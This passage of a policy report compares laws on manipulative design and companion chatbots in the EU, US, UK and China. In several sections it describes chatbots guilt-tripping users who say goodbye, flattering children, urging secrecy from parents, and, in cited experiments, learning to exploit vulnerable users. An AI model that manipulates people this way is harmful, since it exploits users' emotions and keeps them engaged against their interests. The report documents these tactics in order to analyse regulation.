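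Article 10(1) would prohibit any trader from designing or running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but that the ban would no longer be limited to platforms. It would therefore cover the puzzle game. Article 10 also does not require significant harm, so a regulator could act against the half-minute guilt trip if it could show that the reply was likely to manipulate people and that a chatbot's messages are part of its interface.

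People can argue at length about whether a practice is "likely to manipulate", so the proposal also has a blacklist. Part III of Annex I lists deceptive designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Part III contains ten of the annex's 62 banned practices, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

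The list includes repeated requests, but accounts of the entry differ. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes it as covering repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) refers to "nagging pop-ups", citing a count of the ten practices by Euronews, which had seen the text before publication. The first description is broader because it would include emails and chatbot messages, but narrower because it requires a decision to reverse. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, the Commission had defined nagging in the consultation before the proposal as repeatedly requesting or urging a particular choice, with no mention of an earlier refusal.

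If the ban depends on an earlier decision, companies will argue about what counts as one. The puzzle game's maker could say that a player who taps "Not now" has only postponed the decision. Accepting that argument would reward the company for leaving out a "Never" button. Article 29 might prevent this, because it would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules. Neither account of the entry mentions a number of requests or a waiting period, so it is unclear whether a company could ask again after a year. The Digital Markets Act is much easier to apply on this point.

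The Commission could add to the list of deceptive designs by delegated act, a procedure that lets it supplement a law without new legislation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but would extend it to the whole blacklist, since unfair practices also happen offline. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far this power can go, because only the legislature may decide a law's essential elements.

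### Who counts as vulnerable

Under EU consumer law, a practice is normally judged by how it would affect an average consumer. If it targets vulnerable people, a regulator can judge it by its effect on them instead, which makes it easier to call unfair. The 2005 directive defines this group by infirmity, age or credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal refers to disability, age and credulity, and adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

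Sibony and colleagues see this as progress, because it recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's situation as well as from belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal is much less satisfied, arguing that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect and adapt to these states. A recent bereavement would probably be grave enough for Article 5(3), but being tired at midnight or having just escaped losing a level almost certainly wouldn't be. Several members of the European Parliament doubt that the distinction makes sense online at all. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, quotes the Danish social democrat Christel Schaldemose as saying that most people can be cheated online and everyone is at risk.

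The rules on personalised advertising have a similar gap. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health or religion, or if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 omits this. A persuasion profile of an adult usually needs no sensitive data. It might record only that someone responds to countdown timers, and a company could keep using it unless a regulator showed that the resulting interface was manipulative under Article 10. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, calls Article 10 ambitious but complains that advertisers could still sort people by whether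 they see themselves as losers. He would ban all tracking and profiling for advertising.

### An off switch for addictive features

Critics object most to Article 17, which covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let adults switch these features off. A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, would ban them for children.

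The Commission considered making "off" the default for everyone but rejected it, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, also argues that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. She says the switch must be "very visible".

Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in Parliament, predicts another "stupid cookie banner", with users having to make a series of choices before they can use an app. The social democrat Katarina Barley wants the features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of what the general public prefers. The old iPhone setting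 that hid the advertising identifier is better evidence for turning the features off by default, because most people didn't know the setting existed. A switch visible enough for people to notice will interrupt them, and a company could use the same interruptions to ask them to turn the feature back on.

The company may not use the chatbot's guilt-tripping farewell if it is manipulative under Article 10, but if it is only an addictive feature under Article 17, the company may use it on every adult who hasn't switched it off. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to make clear that offering an off switch is no defence for manipulation.

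### AI agents that buy for people

Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf, such as a shopping agent. According to Dolejš, the consumer would have to choose among three levels of autonomy when first using it: confirming every contract, confirming only certain kinds (for instance, those above a price limit), or letting the agent buy without asking. They could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show the price and the seller's identity.

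The law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the impact assessment cites, calls this the most innovative part of the proposal and says its disclosure duty should keep shopping agents from becoming "double agents". The choice of levels gives people some control over how often the software makes requests, which is rare in these laws. But the safest setting also produces the most requests, and someone who has approved 40 small purchases may not read the next request.

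### Enforcement, supporters and industry

Under the proposal, the Commission could itself investigate widespread cross-border infringements and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities in such cases would need the power to fine at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes this period as short, given how many interfaces companies would have to redesign.

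The consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal (*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*). The German researchers quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) also consider it an important update, provided that authorities enforce it consistently. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. This figure includes lost time, so it depends on the value assigned to that time.

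Industry groups say the EU should enforce its existing laws. Bitkom (2026), which represents German digital companies, criticises the additional bureaucracy. According to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025), Apple, Google and TikTok had already argued during the consultation that existing law covers these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees, since existing law often does prohibit deceptive design. But regulators have had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time, and the practices have spread anyway. A blacklist would spare regulators that assessment. To prove nagging, they might need little more than the company's own records, if the final text makes clear what counts as a refusal.

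### The Amazon Prime case

No US federal law generally bans dark patterns. The FTC relies mainly on a law that prohibits "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

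In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other services. According to the complaint, shoppers were asked many times during checkout to join Prime, and the option to buy without it was often harder to find. Some buttons completed the purchase and started a subscription without clearly saying so. To cancel, a member had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The pages reminded members of their benefits and offered them cheaper plans, so people who had decided to leave had to confirm it several times.

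In its case against Amazon, the FTC called it unfair to charge people who hadn't knowingly agreed. Taking money without consent clearly injures people, and they can't reasonably avoid a subscription they don't know they have started. The FTC's other claims relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires sellers of online subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, obtain informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by collecting some customers' billing details before disclosing the terms.

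Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The $2.5 billion total was about 0.4% of Amazon's 2024 revenue of $638 billion. The proposed European maximum of 6% would have been about $38 billion, though regulators rarely impose the maximum.

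The penalty depended on the 2010 law, because the FTC usually can't use its general powers to fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. So the case is a weak precedent for nagging that costs people no money. The puzzle game's panel contains no false statement, which makes deception hard to prove. Unfairness is also hard to prove, because the player can avoid the injury by tapping "Not now" an eighth time, and the FTC would have to persuade a court that it is unreasonable to expect this of anyone.

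## Rules for children and companion chatbots

In the United States, a company generally can't collect a young child's personal information without a parent's consent, however it asks. If the puzzle game's players were eight years old, the FTC therefore wouldn't have to prove that the panel was deceptive or unfair. These older rules cover data, but since 2025 lawmakers have also begun to regulate what a chatbot may say to a child.

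### COPPA and the parent's consent

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed after the FTC's 1998 survey of websites, protects children under 13. It covers commercial websites, apps and connected toys aimed at children. The FTC judges whether a service is aimed at children from features such as its subject, characters and music. The law also covers a general service once the company actually knows a user is under 13. An app for all ages can often stay outside the law if it never asks users their age, but it loses that defence when a user enters a birth date showing they are under 13. The Sendit case involved many users who had stated their age, which matters for this reason.

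A covered company must tell parents what data it collects and get their "verifiable" consent before it collects anything. Parents can consent by, for example, returning a signed form, making a card payment or speaking to staff on a video call. They can later see the data and have it deleted. If a parent doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the company must delete the contact details it used to ask them, so it has little chance to keep asking.

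COPPA also bars a company from making a game, a prize or another activity depend on a child giving more personal information than the activity reasonably needs. KidsCom's compulsory survey and its points for answering questions about products would both break this rule today. The puzzle game would break it, even with a parent's consent, if it locked level 20 until an eight-year-old shared the phone's contacts, or gave out gold coins for them. But the panel over the confetti doesn't break the rule, because the child can tap "Not now" and go on playing. Once a parent has consented to the collection, COPPA doesn't limit how often or when the game asks the child.

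The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need separate parental consent to share a child's data with other companies, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The FTC explained that training AI doesn't qualify for this exception, so a toy company with a parent's consent to record a child talking to a toy needs separate consent to sell the recordings to an AI developer. The definition of personal information now includes voiceprints and face templates, and companies can't keep children's data indefinitely.

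The FTC also proposed requiring companies to get a parent's consent before using a child's data to send notifications encouraging the child to come back. That would have been COPPA's first real limit on repeated prompts, but the FTC left it out of the final rule.

### The UK Children's Code and nudging

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, has applied in full since September 2021. Unlike COPPA, it protects everyone under 18 and applies to any online service that children are likely to use, even if it wasn't made for them. Under one of its 15 standards, companies should not use nudge techniques to lead children to give unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy settings. The Information Commissioner's Office, which wrote the code, gives examples such as a "yes" button much more prominent than "no", or a privacy-friendly choice that takes more steps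 than the alternative.

The large green "Allow" button in the puzzle game would fall under this standard, since the game works without the contacts. A panel that comes back after every refusal arguably would too, because refusing then takes more effort than agreeing. The code is much closer than COPPA to the definition of manipulation used here, because it deals with how the company got the child to agree rather than whether a parent agreed.

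The standard covers nudges only where data or privacy settings are at stake. It does not cover a chatbot that guilt-trips a teenager into chatting for longer, unless the chatbot is also drawing out unnecessary information. A different standard discourages companies from using their data on children to keep children engaged, for instance by offering personalised rewards for longer play. The code does not oppose all nudging, and it encourages nudges towards privacy and taking breaks.

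The regulator and the courts take the code into account when they apply UK data protection law, which carries fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but the code isn't a law itself. The British government also plans to restrict "intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots in general, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality*, and that would cover conversations the code doesn't.

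### What twelve state laws share

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies two duties in all of them. Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI, and must have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

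Ten of the laws give minors extra protection, but New York's original companion law and Rhode Island's don't. The extra duties vary, but typically include tools for parents and reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation, and rewards that keep children engaged.

In most of these states, the duties begin only once the company knows, or should know, that a user is under 18. Colorado requires providers to estimate users' ages, and Georgia does so in some circumstances. Washington bans chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone, while several other states ban this only with minors. Connecticut forbids offering a chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model is capable of writing almost anything, so any provider would find that test very hard to pass if it were read strictly.

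### California's SB 243 and its replacement

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. According to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), it covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Suppose a 15-year-old talks to such a companion for two hours every evening, and the company knows her age.

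SB 243 requires a company to tell a child that she is talking to AI and to take reasonable measures to keep its companion chatbot from producing sexual images or telling her to have sex. The company must also publish a protocol for responding when a user mentions suicide. During a continuous conversation, the chatbot must remind the child to take a break at least every three hours. A child who chats for two hours a day could therefore spend 730 hours a year with a companion without seeing a reminder. The law also doesn't prohibit the companion from telling her that it will be miserable when she leaves.

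An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It would also have required the three-hour reminders for users of all ages. The legislature removed the first requirement and kept the reminders only for known minors, although evidence from gambling suggests that such reminders do very little.

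SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, restores limits on engagement for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, flattering a child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't send notifications or remember earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies may not sell what a child tells the chatbot or use it to target adverts.

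Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the new duties start (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). As written, the law appears to leave a six-month gap in which companies have to provide neither the old reminders nor the new protections.

### New York's ban on simulated feeling

New York's S9051B takes a different approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The official text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. Several describe manipulation directly:

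- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
- presenting replies as the chatbot's own opinions or as emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- encouraging the user to keep the conversations secret or to avoid other people

Under another rule, a chatbot may not use what a minor told it about their health, well-being or personal matters if it learned this more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session. The second condition is usually stricter, though people often call the rule a twelve-hour limit. The law doesn't define a session, but if a boy starts a new one by closing the app and reopening it ten minutes later, the chatbot can no longer bring up what he said.

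The table applies the three laws to things a companion chatbot might do with a 15-year-old whose age the company knows. The entries are interpretations of the laws, and no court has confirmed them.

| What the chatbot does | SB 243 | Adam's Law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it will be sad if she leaves | Allowed | Restricted | Banned |
| Asks about yesterday's argument with a friend | Allowed | Off by default | Banned |
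| Tells her to hide the chats from her parents | Allowed | Restricted | Banned |
| Says "one more thing" when she says goodbye | Allowed | Arguable | Probably allowed |

The curiosity hook in the last row was the most effective tactic in the farewell experiments, but these laws are least likely to cover it because it involves no flattery and no claim that the chatbot has feelings. New York bans outputs that optimise engagement, but only where they override the chatbot's safety rules.

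California and New York also differ in what a company has to show. In California, a company can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable measures, and it must undergo independent audits (smaller companies are exempt until 2032). New York's definition covers a feature that produces a banned output "at any point" in an interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, warns that it is unclear whether one unexpected reply would count as a violation, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

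### The EU KIDS Act

The EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions in May 2026, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted for the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September, would create one. Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the proposal.

Article 14 covers companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid features that simulate a relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Games and social networks couldn't switch on a built-in companion automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

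Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but small companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide revenue, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. LaCasse describes the duties as applying to very large platforms, but this seems inconsistent with the monitoring exemption, which small companies wouldn't need if the duties didn't cover them.

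### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. Unlike the American laws, the measures give adults much the same protection as children, though the rules for children are stricter. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

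The draft was unusually direct about manipulation. It prohibited "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, and it barred providers from designing services to replace people's social lives or get them addicted. A service had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, let people leave easily, and stop promptly when someone asked to quit by pressing a button or typing a keyword. Under that rule, a companion couldn't answer "gtg" ("got to go") by pleading with the user to stay. None of the American laws described here has such a simple rule about goodbyes, though a company could follow one without having to define dependency.

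### Dependency is hard to test before release

Roeingh's main objection to the KIDS Act is that nobody knows how a provider could test for dependency in advance. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say that it missed them, and invite them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. Each message could pass a safety check, but months of them might lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people. A 10-year-old and a 17-year-old may also react differently to the same design.

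Lawmakers can regulate behaviour that companies can observe, as New York and California do. Before releasing a chatbot, a company can have simulated teenagers say goodbye to it and count the manipulative replies, in the kind of audit that De Freitas and colleagues ran on six companion apps.

If a company tests its chatbot's replies to 200 goodbyes and finds no manipulation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With a million goodbyes a day, that would mean up to 15,000 manipulative replies daily. The company could reasonably tell a Californian regulator that it had taken sensible measures, but New York's attorney general might count each of those replies as a violation.

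Counting replies also wouldn't detect a dependency that grew out of harmless-looking replies. To detect that, companies would have to follow users after release and compare similar groups with and without features such as memory. Article 14 requires monitoring as well as testing, but it doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, which Roeingh sees as a gap. The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest he is right to worry, since their chatbot learned to exploit vulnerable users purely from training on approval.

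### Age checks collect more data

A company can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children, and finding out means collecting information about everyone. The tech industry group CCIA Europe told Reuters that identity documents and data linking children to their parents would attract criminals. Agustín Reyna, who heads the consumer organisation BEUC, supports better protection for children but warns that age verification raises serious privacy concerns. In 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. The contractor had the photos partly because users were appealing decisions about their age.

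Age checks also misclassify some users. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, 1,000 of them are minors, and face-scanning software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would let 50 minors through as adults and wrongly treat 450 adults as minors. Those adults would have to accept the children's version or provide more proof of age. Even perfectly accurate software would have to scan the faces of all 9,000 adults to find the 1,000 minors.

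Lawmakers have tried to reduce the data involved. New York requires companies to delete the information immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions, and to offer at least one method that doesn't need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous. California relies mainly on an age signal from the phone. Eichen and Leong explain that the operating system asks for the user's age during account setup, then tells each app only whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. This is much less intrusive than letting every app scan faces, but the signal is only as reliable as the age entered. The signal also doesn't help when someone opens a chatbot in a browser.

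A company can avoid age checks under Adam's Law by giving every user the children's protections. That would suit a simple homework helper. But the company would also have to keep memory off and limit everyone to two hours a day unless it actually knew that a user was an adult, so many adults would still end up proving their age.

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends relying on parents instead, since families differ in what they want for their children. Parental controls need less data about strangers, but they work only if parents set them up and the software works. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows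 that parents can't count on being warned.

### Conflicting state rules

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which describes the resulting requirements as increasingly fragmented. A small company may struggle to work out which rules apply to it.

However, a provider can usually comply with two different laws by following the stricter one. Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same age-estimation methods will satisfy both California and Colorado. The drawback is that the strictest state then decides what children in other states can use.

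California requires companies to switch off chatbot memory but exempts information needed for a child's safety, and the EU proposal has a similar exception. New York's rule on confidences has none. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. In New York, the chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child. The same problem would arise if a teenager had talked about suicide the evening before. A company that applied New York's rule nationwide would make its chatbot worse at protecting children in every state. That is a good reason to add a safety exception to the New York law, but a weaker reason to have no state laws.

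### Do the definitions catch useful assistants?

New York's law covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that companies may have to restrict tutoring tools and coding assistants, and that the vague wording raises free speech concerns. The Business Council, an employers' group, makes a similar complaint about an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), also thinks several categories are broadly worded or undefined. For example, if a child admits to being bullied and the chatbot replies that it is proud of them for telling it, the reply could be kindness or illegal flattery.

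The law exempts customer service bots and tools for research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A general assistant wouldn't be exempt just because it helps with homework, but a maths tutor that answers only maths questions might be.

The usual objection to regulating only companion chatbots is that people form attachments to general assistants too. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the same technology and design. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025, allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged him. ChatGPT is sold as an assistant, so a law limited to products advertised as friends would not cover it.

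Narrow definitions also cause problems. SB 243 exempts a video game character that can discuss only the game, so it wouldn't apply if a character in the puzzle game told children they had hurt its feelings by refusing to share contacts. New York's law has no exemption for games and would ban the same message if generative AI produced it in a continuing conversation.

A broad definition makes sense if the list of banned behaviour is precise. New York has combined a broad definition with some vague prohibitions, so the industry's complaint is partly fair. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, and including examples of acceptable encouragement in them would remove much of the uncertainty.

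### What enforcement has shown

COPPA has produced by far the most cases, including the $275 million penalty against Epic Games. In 2013, the social network Path paid $800,000 over claims that it had collected children's information without consent. The FTC also accused Path's app of copying users' address books without asking. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in 2023 over allegations that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings for years and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them.

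These cases mainly concerned missing consent or data kept too long, which investigators can establish from a company's records without deciding whether a child was manipulated. But the app tests by Reyes and colleagues suggest that many apps still did not comply with COPPA two decades after Congress passed it.

Action against companion chatbots has so far relied largely on older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because its age checks were inadequate. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. Settlements can compensate families, but they don't establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. That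 case could show what states can achieve without a law specific to chatbots.

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children, how they earn money from engagement, and how they handle what users confide. The FTC used a power meant for studying an industry, not for prosecuting a company. Its earlier study of social media and video streaming took almost four years, so the findings may not come soon. In October 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such demands, which seem to be part of a separate investigation.

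Brinsa writes that Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings and that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users' chat histories, on condition that the records can be transferred without asking users again. This account comes from a single commentator. If it is accurate, a court may have to decide whether a company can sell what teenagers confided to a chatbot, and may have to do so before California's ban on selling such data takes effect in July 2027.
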